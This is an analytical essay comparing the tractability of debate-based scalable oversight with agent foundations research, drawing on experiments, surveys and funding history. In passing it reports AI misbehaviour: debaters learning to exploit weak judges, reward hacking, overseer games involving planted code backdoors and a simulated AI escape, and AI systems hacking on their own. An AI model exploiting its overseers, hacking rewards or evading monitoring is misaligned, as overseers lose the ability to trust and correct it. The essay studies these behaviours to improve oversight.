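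An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of its authors found and corrected it. Researchers therefore have a partial answer to obfuscated arguments, but they don't know how many important questions have stable arguments.

### Experiments with weaker judges

Most experiments compare debate with a judge who answers alone or with "consultancy", in which one system argues for an answer and has no opponent. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a simpler method, letting people chat with an unreliable language model while answering questions. Participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without help.

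The debate studies of 2023 and 2024 gave mixed results, partly because they differed in what the judge could see. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) gave the debaters a passage that was hidden from the judge, and found that debate beat consultancy. Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI judges on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. Some of the earlier gain may have come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

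Consultancy was also easy to beat. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that debate had the advantage when experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. A model that chose its own answer would probably mislead the judge less often.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both advantages: the judge saw the whole problem, and no model had to defend an answer it assessed as wrong. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, another copy agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's score over consultancy. The score averages performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting every solution.

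| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

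Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since the second pair has a larger gap than the first and gained nothing. In the three successful pairings, judges endorsed wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. This fits poorly with the theory, in which most of the benefit comes from the long back-and-forth. But five pairings are a small sample, and the experiment did not test what rebuttals might add during training.

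Results with human judges are more encouraging, though the judges' initial accuracy was low. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, collected 507 judgements from people on little-known scientific and technological topics. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one of two opposing statements. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate but changed little with consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

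This is a real improvement, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Weighted voting among several judges reached 65.3% accuracy. AI judges had less consistent results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be chance.

Adversarial debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two models worked through their disagreement together instead of trying to win. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative format, while stronger judges did about 3% worse. The comparison used only one pair of models, so it is weak evidence about judges in general.

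### What happens as the gap widens

Oversight matters most when the overseer is much weaker than the system, so results at a single capability gap aren't enough. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had many pairs of models play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent. In Debate, the overseer was the judge. In Mafia, villagers tried to identify a hidden enemy. In Backdoor Code, the overseer looked for faults planted in programs, and in Wargames it tried to stop a simulated AI from escaping.

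They measured general ability with Elo scores, a type of rating first used in chess, which they took from a website where people compare two models' answers. A model rated 400 points above another should win about 10 out of 11 comparisons. They then fitted lines relating skill at each game to general ability, and used those lines to estimate the overseer's chance of success.

| Game | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
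| --- | --- |
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate's success rate of 51.7% at that gap means the judge gets almost nothing from the debate, since a judge who guesses is right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other games, so debate's much higher success rate overstates its advantage over them.

The slopes of the lines are more encouraging. On three of the four question sets, stronger judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at winning against a given judge. On the fourth, ability made little difference for either side. In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the attacker gained more from general ability than the overseer did. Even there, stronger attackers mostly produced more working backdoors and did not hide them better.

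Engels and colleagues also considered bridging a large gap in steps, with a trusted model overseeing a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so four steps that each succeed 95% of the time give an 81% chance overall if failures are independent, and twenty give 36%. More steps make each gap smaller but add more chances to fail. In their model, success generally falls as the total gap grows, even with the best number of steps. Their estimates assume that the fitted lines stay straight, and the models acted out hostile roles only because a prompt told them to.

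### Training, and what companies use

Better verdicts from a judge help safety mainly if training on them produces better models. This is a harder test, because training rewards any argument that wins, including one that exploits the judge's mistakes. Carro and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Wells and colleagues in which training against a weaker AI judge improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

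The most favourable result so far concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task properly. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Alice proposes a solution, Bob criticises it, Alice replies and a judge decides. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human rater. Carro and colleagues call their study the first evidence that debate training leads to less reward hacking than standard RLAIF. The study directly addresses the worry about training, but it can't show what would happen with a model far more capable than its judge.

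According to Elasky and colleagues, when a task has no automatic check, developers rely substantially on labels from human experts and ratings from language models, usually through RLHF or RLAIF. RLAIF by itself counts as scalable oversight only in that it saves human time. Elasky and colleagues also cite evidence that written criticism from a model helps people find flaws in summaries and code, although the model sometimes reports problems that don't exist. Such criticism is much simpler than a full debate and resembles the single critique that provided most of the benefit in their own experiments.

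### Why the direction looks feasible

Scalable oversight researchers can find out quickly whether an idea works. They can take a question with a known answer, hide the answer from a weak judge and measure how often a protocol leads the judge to it. A common design, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 under the name "sandwiching", uses non-experts as judges and experts to supply the right answers. The judges are less capable than the model, but the experts' answers can still be used to check the results. Today's models are good enough to serve as debaters, and researchers can repeat the test with stronger debaters as new models are released.

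Failures in human trials also exposed the problem of obfuscated arguments, and theorists then designed a protocol specifically to address it. Elasky and colleagues found conditions under which debate helps, so a developer can check for those conditions before using it. All of this is evidence that scalable oversight is highly tractable.

Bowman and colleagues called their results an encouraging sign that scalable oversight would be "tractable to study with present models". That claim has held up well, but being able to study the problem with present models is only limited evidence that it can be solved for the future systems that matter most.

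### Does measured progress carry over to much stronger systems?

The best argument that oversight can keep working as models get further ahead of humans comes from the structure of debate. The theory depends on Bob's computing power relative to Alice's and sets no limit on how far both are ahead of the human. If a debate reliably narrows to one simple inference, as in the earlier example of a very long proof, making both models smarter doesn't make that inference harder to check.

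Some of the experiments fit this argument. Engels and colleagues found that stronger debaters didn't gain an advantage over a given judge, and in Elasky and colleagues' study only the most capable pairings benefited. Earlier work that Elasky and colleagues review found that models become better critics as they grow, but their answers also become harder to criticise. Whether oversight keeps up depends on which of these changes is faster.

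The argument against is that researchers need to know the right answers to their test questions, so they use code with tests, logic puzzles or facts that experts have settled, whereas debate is meant for questions where nobody knows the answer. Elasky and colleagues say that transfer from checkable tasks to vaguer ones, such as designing scientific experiments, is a hypothesis they did not test. Arguments about the vaguer tasks may rest on human judgements that are wrong in consistent ways, and a debater trained against those judgements for long enough can learn to rely on the errors.

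Success at small gaps can also be almost no evidence that a method works at large ones. Suppose you give equal odds to two hypotheses: that debate works at any gap, and that it works only while the judge can follow most of the argument. If success in today's experiments has a 90% chance under both, seeing it doesn't change the odds. An experiment that varies the gap is more useful. If steady accuracy over a wide range of gaps has a 90% chance under the first hypothesis and a 45% chance under the second, seeing it raises the probability of the first from 50% to 67%. The estimates from Engels and colleagues are of this kind, and their figure for debate at a gap of 400 points is close to guessing.

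Such experiments have limits. Irving, now chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told 80,000 Hours that he expects a crucial change as models pass human ability. He said people can usually tell whether a model's work is good below that level, but beyond it models will increasingly determine the feedback that trains their successors. He thinks that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

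Sandwiching stops working at the same point, because it needs an expert who knows better than the model. Researchers could still use automatic checks, such as software tests and formal proof checkers, to test how well debate works between superhuman systems. But developers need debate least on the tasks that those checks cover.

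## How feasible has agent foundations proved?

Agent foundations researchers prove theorems about idealised agents, and nobody has a measure of how much closer a theorem brings them to a safe AI system. They can't test an idea the way debate researchers do, by hiding a known answer from a weak judge. The evidence on feasibility comes mostly from the theorems and from funders who have had to decide whether to pay for more of them.

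### The case for a theory of agents

The simplest statement of the case comes from someone who doubted it. Daniel Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, assessed the central part of agent foundations for Open Philanthropy, where he led the work on technical AI safety. He and his colleagues spent more than 100 hours trying to write down detailed arguments for the research. They found these unpersuasive, and Dewey fell back on a short one:

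1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people may be unable to intervene once a system is capable enough.
2. Designers who have no satisfying account of how a system should reason and make decisions will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to cause catastrophic misalignment.

Designers should therefore understand reasoning and decision-making before they build such a system. The argument doesn't depend on any particular failure, because deep understanding is meant to protect against unforeseen problems too. Dewey compares it to the case for basic science. Maxwell and Turing worked on things they found confusing, and engineers later relied on the results.

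Nate Soares of MIRI accepted the summary in the comments but rephrased the third step to say that many choices that look small early in a design can make the finished system extremely hard to align. His example was the C programming language, whose designers chose in the early 1970s to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length. A program that misses the marker continues into whatever comes next in memory, and attackers still exploit this.

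Soares did not think that AI code had to be free of bugs or proven safe. He thought a serious flaw would most likely either stop the system from working or make it misaligned in a way its developers could see. If a safety-conscious team failed, he thought it would most likely be because it couldn't get advanced AI to work at all, or because it could easily tell that its system was misaligned but couldn't find out how to fix it in a reasonable time.

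### What the field has produced

One of the problems on MIRI's agenda is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts you could work out but haven't. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it requires you to be sure of everything that follows from what you are already sure of. Under that rule, you should already know the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, but a sensible person who hasn't computed it would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10%.

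In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues formalised reasoning about unproven mathematical statements as logical induction, which treats the reasoner as a market. Each day the market sets prices between 0 and 1 on mathematical statements, while a slow theorem-prover settles a few more of them. No trader with a reasonably fast strategy should be able to make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the market kept pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 0.30, a trader could keep profiting by selling that bet on digit after digit. Unless some fast method predicts the digits better than chance, the price has to settle near 0.10, long before anyone computes them. Garrabrant and colleagues found an algorithm that meets this requirement, but it is far too slow for practical use.

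Rice and Manheim mention logical induction alongside another result, Löbian cooperation. Its proof is short enough to show what success looks like in this field. Two programs that can read each other's source code play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by defecting but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If each tries to simulate the other, neither finishes. Patrick LaVictoire and colleagues (2014) considered a program that instead looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

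Each copy of this program cooperates only if it can prove that the other does, so it isn't obvious what two copies will do. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, settles the question. Write □C for "there is a proof of C". The theorem is that if you can prove □C → C, you can prove C. Let C be "both programs cooperate".

1. Suppose □C. Then there is a proof, for each program, that it cooperates.
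2. Each program finds the proof about its opponent and cooperates, so C is true.
3. These two steps amount to a proof of □C → C.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof of C.
5. Both programs find it and cooperate.

An opponent can't exploit the program either. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, the program cooperates only with opponents that cooperate back.

In effect, an agent has predicted another agent as complex as itself without simulating it. An embedded agent would need to do something like this to reason about its copies or successors. The proof puts no limit on how long either program can search, but Andrew Critch later extended the result to programs with limited resources, in a paper announced in MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020). Neural networks still don't choose their actions by searching for proofs, so the theorem can't be used to predict how two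 language models would treat each other.

Work on embedded agency has produced frameworks as well as theorems. MIRI (2020) described two of these frameworks as the most interesting research it had made public that year. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, addresses the problem that Emmy cannot store a full description of her world. Emmy would hold a set of probability distributions and choose the action with the best worst-case result. She could then use a partial description, such as "every second bit is 0", without any view on the other bits. Cartesian Frames, by Garrabrant, represents an agent's options as the rows of a table and the environment's as the columns. Researchers can use it to compare ways of dividing the same world into an agent and its environment.

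This work is precise, but none of it is close to an AI system that someone could build. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls the embedded agency agenda "highly speculative" because the agenda makes managing the risk depend on breakthroughs in very old puzzles about self-reference.

### Dewey's 20% and 10%

Dewey agreed that existing theories such as AIXI were unsatisfying and that some design mistakes would be catastrophic. But he gave only about a 20% chance that highly reliable agent design would significantly help researchers build aligned systems by the time advanced AI became possible. This estimate assumed that the work was highly mature and that people had done relatively little other alignment research. Assuming a reasonable amount of other research, he put the chance at about 10%, and he thought this figure should guide decisions.

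His main doubt was whether the theory would apply to real systems, and he put the chance that it would at roughly 25%. He could find no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for reasoning to predict, explain or fix a problem in an AI system. AIXI was the closest to a finished theory of this kind, but nobody seemed to have applied it, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers told him that it inspired them. He thought that if such theories were going to help with advanced systems, some of them should already help with current ones.

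He also suspected that a practical approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal version attractive. The concepts might also be unsuited to analysing real systems. In principle, you can describe a neural network that predicts its inputs as an approximation to Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that considers every computable hypothesis and favours simple ones, but that description might not help you see how the network will fail. Much of Dewey's 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look very different from the AI of 2017.

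Another reason was that few AI researchers supported the work. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to review five of MIRI's papers, and the reviews suggested that the work had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical research. Dewey considered whether MIRI, being outside academia, had just communicated the work poorly. He had seen something similar with MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a significant step forward but which few philosophers had taken up. But the reviewers had understood the papers, and AI researchers had shown much more interest in other topics MIRI proposed, such as corrigibility, which means getting a system to accept correction.

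The fall from 20% to 10% came from a rival approach, which Dewey called "learning to reason from humans". He based it largely on Paul Christiano's writing, and it is closely related to scalable oversight. Developers would train a system to reason in ways that match human demonstrations or win human approval. The system could then make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps, each of which people had endorsed. It wouldn't need to imitate people perfectly, because even a vague understanding of humans is enough to know that they don't want to be killed. Dewey admitted that these arguments were loose, and that parts of MIRI's agenda might prove necessary to make the rival approach reliable.

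Both percentages assume that the research has already matured, so in the formula for expected value they belong to importance (I), not the chance of success (T). Dewey gave no estimate of the chance that the field will mature in time. If it were 10%, for example, his 10% would imply a 1% chance that the research significantly helps.

He was more favourable to funding the work than one would expect from these numbers. It was neglected, MIRI could put more money to use quickly, and some careful people he trusted were much more optimistic than he was. But he expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's grants to come from bringing in people who understood both machine learning and its risks, and this research attracted few of them. He wanted enough of it to continue for people to find out whether it was more important than it looked. MIRI seemed about the right size for that, and he was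 ambivalent about funding its growth. One commenter thought that even a 10% chance of playing a key part in avoiding catastrophe would justify putting every available person on the problem.

### What the critics and defenders disagree about

Soares thought AIXI was a poor test case. It combines ideas the field already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching a tree of possible actions, so putting them together added little. He preferred the examples of Shannon, Turing, Bayes and Judea Pearl, who developed a mathematical theory of causes. Machine-learning researchers use Bayesian arguments to justify their designs, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way.

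Another commenter made a similar point about software in which several processes share the same data. Programmers use temporal logic to state requirements such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". The logic leaves out most of what the program does, but it helps them avoid a kind of error that is very easy to make.

These replies describe something less ambitious than the complete theory Dewey was assessing. Rice and Manheim's four arguments for the work make the difference clearer, because each requires the theory to do something different and is open to different objections.

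| Case | What the research must achieve | Main objections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incidental utility | Some useful understanding | The work may do net harm if it advances AI capabilities |
| Deconfusion | Much less confusion about agency | Other research also reduces confusion, and an imprecise theory may not reach real systems |
| Precise specification | A theory good enough to build one safe system | Good reasoning may be too messy for a precise theory, or the theory too costly to use |
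| Prediction | A theory that covers any agent, however opaque | The same as for precise specification, with more to prove |

The three cases other than incidental utility are meant to show that agent foundations is the most important alignment research. That is true only if safety work based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed and at least one of the three cases holds. Dewey disputed both conditions.

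Rice and Manheim read Dewey's doubts as an objection to precise specification, but Soares was mostly arguing for deconfusion. He expected a better understanding of agents to help with many failures, including systems that deceive their programmers. The lack of any application for complete sets of axioms is weaker evidence against the argument for deconfusion than against the one for precise specification. But the argument for deconfusion is also harder to test, since almost any gain in understanding could count in its favour.

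Some commenters questioned the comparison itself. One worried that Christiano's approach looked better only because far fewer people had criticised it. Christiano replied that his approach was also much more concrete, and so easier to criticise, and that many of its difficulties would come up in MIRI's work too. Logical inductors, for example, can be unreliable in much the same way as trained models. Three years later, Barnes and Christiano's report on obfuscated arguments supported both points. It showed that the approach had serious problems that had not yet been found, and that researchers could find them fairly quickly by trying it out.

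Another objection concerned the advisers. All four technical advisers on the MIRI grant had a background in machine learning or favoured approaches based on it, and two of them worked at OpenAI. In *What just happened?*, a history of the alignment field, Richard Ngo (2026) argues that Dewey deferred to people who didn't yet take the risk from advanced AI seriously. This may be true of some of the outside reviewers. But Dewey gave the most weight to the advisers, who he thought understood why alignment mattered. One of them, Christiano, had started out on MIRI's approach before moving towards machine learning.

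### What MIRI did next

MIRI began focusing on agent foundations in 2013, according to its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*. In 2017 it moved most of its effort to new research directions that involved much more engineering. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* reported limited progress on these, and Soares wrote that the push had "largely failed", referring to the 2017 programme rather than to agent foundations. MIRI kept its Agent Foundations team at the same size through 2021 and 2022 and made no effort to expand it.

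In 2023, MIRI made policy and public communication its main priorities because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI (2024) announced in June 2024 that it was parting ways with the Agent Foundations team. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had become increasingly pessimistic about the work producing significant results "within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus or making it an independent group sponsored by MIRI.

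Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) described the decision as eliminating the team. More than a month after losing his job, Demski had not secured funding to continue.

MIRI's stated reason was timeliness. It praised the team's "stellar work", and an employee commenting on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser still thought the team had been an excellent bet at the time. But when MIRI polled most of its researchers in late 2023, the median forecast was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level general abilities, was nine years away, which is not long for slow theoretical work.

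MIRI's decision is not evidence that scalable oversight is a better direction, because MIRI thought most other alignment research avoided the core difficulties too. Soares and Yudkowsky didn't think humans should attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence, and wanted to find ways to make people smarter first. MIRI's end-of-year update for 2024 called an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments jointly suspended the most advanced AI research. Someone more hopeful about oversight can still accept MIRI's judgement that agent foundations is slow.

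### How Dewey's reasons have held up

Dewey was right that if advanced AI came soon, it would resemble the machine learning of the time. Ngo, who now works on agent foundations, grants that AI companies have come much closer to AGI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence, but he denies that this justifies doing alignment research in the same style.

The lack of applications is still a serious problem. A commenter on Ngo's history, whom the Löbian cooperation paper credits with its main result, wrote that he doesn't think agent foundations has much connection to aligning the AIs that companies are developing now. He loves it as mathematics and philosophy but dislikes overselling it. This is only one person's view, but his own work in the field gives him good reason to claim the opposite if he believed it.

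Another commenter was more hopeful about several other kinds of theory. One was computational mechanics, which studies what a system has to keep track of to predict its inputs. Another was singular learning theory, which relates how a network learns to the geometry of the function that training minimises. The commenter also mentioned multi-agent game theory and attempts to define agents using causal graphs, but said none of this was ready to use in practical AI systems. Ngo counts the game theory and the causal graphs as agent foundations, and under a definition that broad, the field looks more active than the fate of MIRI's team would suggest.

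John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis can be compared more directly with trained models. The hypothesis is that very different learners will arrive at many of the same high-level concepts, because those concepts capture the information that matters from a distance. In experiments, separately trained networks have come to represent data in similar ways, which fits the hypothesis. To use it for safety, though, developers would have to find a concept such as "what the user wants" inside an advanced model and direct the model's planning towards it, and the experiments don't show that they could.

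The field also still has few advocates. In 2022, Rice and Manheim wrote that none of the academic disciplines it touches had embraced or fully evaluated it. There are exceptions, such as a logic professor who told Ngo that a 2013 paper by Christiano and colleagues on probabilistic logic should be in every logic textbook. This praise is good evidence that the mathematics is deep, but not that it will help anyone build an AI system.

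Ngo blames much of this on money. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was $500,000. The following year it gave MIRI $3.75 million, compared with almost $10 million for university groups and $30 million for OpenAI. In Ngo's view, this made MIRI a small part of a field it had founded. If so, funding decisions like the one Dewey was defending partly caused the shortage of advocates, so the shortage isn't independent confirmation that he was right. But it isn't clear that a larger grant would have produced more theorems, because MIRI was then moving its effort into the engineering-heavy programme.

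Dewey's prediction about the rival approach was half right. Developers do train their systems on human examples and feedback, as he expected. He also expected that if this left dangerous gaps, some would probably show up early, in systems too weak to cause a catastrophe. Ngo cites the recent cases of AI systems hacking on their own as evidence that technical safety research has not gone as well as its supporters claim. One of those supporters agreed that the incidents show a problem with current AI systems, but still thought other kinds of research were fruitful. An incident would support agent foundations in particular only if it came from a gap that a theory of agents could fill.

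### No solution yet, or no progress?

Nobody has solved any of the main problems in *Embedded Agency*, but this is weaker evidence against the field than it seems, because so few people have tried. A commenter on MIRI's 2024 strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had developed original lines of attack on alignment. Twenty people working for ten years would make 200 researcher-years. Suppose you initially thought there was a 50% chance that a solution existed, and that finding it would take between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, with each doubling of effort in that range equally likely to be enough. If a solution existed, the chance of finding it by now would be ln(20) / ln(1,000), or about 43%. The failure to find one should therefore lower your probability that a solution exists from 50% to about 36%.

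The same commenter argued that conceptual progress often arrives suddenly. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the medium thought to carry light, before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. Ngo similarly answers people who think intelligence is too messy for an elegant theory by saying that motion also looked messy before Newton. These examples show that a breakthrough is possible, but they come from fields that had one, and research programmes that failed are easier to forget. A field close to a breakthrough and a field making no progress may both go years without visible results, so waiting doesn't distinguish them very well.

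How the results relate to each other is more informative. If later theorems drop assumptions that earlier ones needed, the theory is moving towards real systems, as it did when Critch extended Löbian cooperation to programs with limited resources. A series of new frameworks that nobody builds on would be a bad sign. Ngo thinks that Löbian cooperation and MIRI's decision theory contain very deep insights, but concedes that people haven't yet built on them in ways that make this obvious.

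A prediction about a trained model would be even stronger evidence. In his replies to comments, Dewey suggested looking at AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. It had to estimate the results of calculations too long to carry out, so it was dealing with logical uncertainty. Researchers could use the theory to predict a failure in such a system, preferably one that nobody had noticed, and then check. Dewey said that attempts to apply such theories to real systems were the most likely thing to make him more optimistic. Several serious attempts that found nothing would count heavily against precise specification and prediction.

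They would count less against deconfusion, which could succeed without any theorem applying to a neural network. The test for deconfusion is whether people who build or test AI systems use its concepts. Ngo's best example is the idea that a trained system can have goals of its own that differ from its training objective. He credits the idea to the early online community around MIRI, and thinks it has become so familiar that people forget it was once new. This is real progress, but it came from careful verbal reasoning about AI and didn't need the mathematics.

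## How can feasibility be judged before the work is done?

The records of debate and agent foundations describe past work, but someone choosing a direction has to predict the next several years. They can ask experts for a forecast, look for signs that a problem is ready to be solved, or spend a few weeks on the part of the work most likely to fail.

### Asking experts

O'Brien and colleagues ran their survey from December 2024 to March 2025. They invited 515 researchers, and 53 took part. Each respondent picked categories that matched their expertise. For the areas in those categories, they rated their agreement with two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement was about the area's importance, and the other was about its tractability, meaning the progress that another $10 million would bring within two years.

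O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied the two average ratings and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on each statement.

| Area | What researchers do | Importance | Tractability | Raters | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring of AI agents | Build automated tools that track what agents do | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 | 4 |
| Debate | Have models argue before a judge | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 | 32 |
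| Eliciting latent knowledge | Get a model to report what it knows | 4.25 | 3.25 | 8 | 39 |
| Iterated distillation and amplification | Use weaker AIs, working on split-up tasks, to train stronger ones | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 | 47 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | Work out formal rules for how an agent should choose | 3.70 | 3.20 | 10 | 53 |
| Embedded agency | Study how an agent can reason about a world that contains it | 3.55 | 3.09 | 11 | 59 |
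| Recursive reward modelling | Split a task into parts that are easier to reward | 3.22 | 3.13 | 9 and 8 | 63 |

These tractability ratings are surprisingly close for two directions that people place at opposite ends of the scale. The four oversight areas (debate, latent knowledge, amplification and reward modelling) average 3.28, and the two agent foundations areas average 3.15. Their importance ratings differ by about twice as much, at 3.89 and 3.63.

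Even the gap in importance depends on what counts as oversight. O'Brien and colleagues' scalable oversight category includes RLAIF and better ways of finding out what people want, but not latent knowledge. With this grouping, scalable oversight averages 3.26 for tractability and 3.60 for importance, so it no longer leads in importance.

RLAIF scored 3.10 for importance and 2.80 for tractability, lower than embedded agency on both. This is odd for a method that AI companies already use heavily, but perhaps another $10 million would add little to work they already pay for.

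Monitoring of AI agents scored well above both directions, in line with the rest of the survey, where evaluation and monitoring took most of the top places. Topics in the theory of deep learning, such as how training finds good solutions, ranked lowest, below the theory of agents.

### How far to trust the ratings

Debate's lead over embedded agency in tractability is 0.41 points, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between an average of 10 ratings and an average of 11 has a standard error of

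√(1/10 + 1/11) ≈ 0.44

Monitoring was rated 1.13 points higher than embedded agency, and its raters agreed unusually closely. The gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The samples were small and may also have been biased. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited researchers who had led papers chosen as examples of each area, and respondents then selected their own categories. Many of the people who rated debate or embedded agency may therefore work on that topic or something close to it. Responses were anonymous, so nobody can check whether people favoured their own field. Debate and embedded agency were also in different categories, so the two groups of raters may barely overlap. A higher rating for debate could mean that it is more tractable, or just that debate researchers are more optimistic.

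The importance statement has a low threshold for harm, at 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, so a direction that would prevent one bad industrial accident and one that would prevent human extinction can both earn a 5. In the earlier invented example, agent foundations was worth considering because success had a value of 30 in world B, compared with 1 for scalable oversight. Someone who believes the values differ that much can't express it on a five-point scale.

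The two-year window also disadvantages slow work. O'Brien and colleagues list nine areas that raters considered important but less tractable, and suggest that such areas may need longer and larger programmes. The list includes latent knowledge and amplification but excludes decision theory and embedded agency because their importance ratings were below 4.

Agent foundations received slightly lower average ratings than debate for both importance and tractability, so these ratings don't support the common view that it is unusually important but unusually hard. But the importance statement also covers using the solutions, so a rater who doubted that theorems would ever apply to real systems might have lowered the importance rating instead of the tractability rating.

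No one can convert a rating of 3.5 into a probability. Dewey's estimates for highly reliable agent design came from one person, but they were probabilities, so they could be used to calculate expected value.

### Newer surveys

The 2025 ratings are older than most of the evidence on debate. Respondents had not seen prover-estimator debate or the 2026 trials with human and AI judges, and some might rate debate differently now.

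Newer surveys mostly cover topics other than feasibility. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the views of 272 experts on how severe various risks are, who is vulnerable to them and who is responsible for them. It does not cover which risks would be easiest to reduce, and it recommends a separate study of how effective and tractable the possible remedies are.

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), more than 20 experts chose the ten most important and ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security. The cost-effectiveness score accounts for importance, the effort required and how much others are already addressing the problem. This score is closer to what someone choosing a direction needs than the 2025 ranking, which left out neglectedness. However, AI security is a different subject from either direction here.

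*The Singapore Consensus* lists technical research priorities, though O'Brien and colleagues noted that its 2025 edition didn't rank them. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended the May 2026 meeting for *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). That is a broader group than the 53 survey respondents, but discussing priorities at a meeting is different from rating each area separately.

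### How many people already work on each direction

Headcounts are a more direct guide to neglectedness. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 68 organisations had the equivalent of about 620 full-time staff working on technical AI safety in September 2025. Another edition of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives 604. Only three of the active groups are categorised as agent foundations: Dovetail with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Those eight people make up 1.3% of the total. The analysis lists another ten people at MIRI, which it marks as closed in 2024.

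This is probably an undercount. A commenter pointed out that the analysis counts people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, but misses academics who do the same work under another name. It also leaves out some independent researchers, such as John Wentworth. But even if the true number for agent foundations were three times as high, it would be only 24 people.

Scalable oversight is harder to count. The analysis includes it in a miscellaneous category and gives each organisation only one category, so all 40 people it counts at Anthropic appear under interpretability. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a "Scalable Alignment" team at Anthropic and an "amplified oversight" team at Google DeepMind. It also estimates headcounts for some research agendas:

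- weak-to-strong generalisation, in which weaker models supervise stronger ones: 2 to 20 people
- supervising AIs that improve other AIs: 1 to 10 people
- iterative alignment, the everyday work of adjusting models' outputs through training: more than 500 people

Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry, so these figures are rough. Scalable oversight could have a few dozen people or several hundred, depending on how much everyday training someone counts as part of it. An earlier edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, said the big labs seemed to be "betting the farm on scalable oversight". That suggests agent foundations is the more neglected of the two, though nobody has a good count for scalable oversight.

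Headcounts also affect how to read the survey. Suppose a researcher costs $200,000 a year, so $10 million pays for 25 people for two years. Hiring them would grow an agent foundations field of 8 people to 33, about two doublings, and a field of 100 to 125, about a third of a doubling. If the money bought the same progress in both fields, the larger field would make about six times as much progress per doubling.

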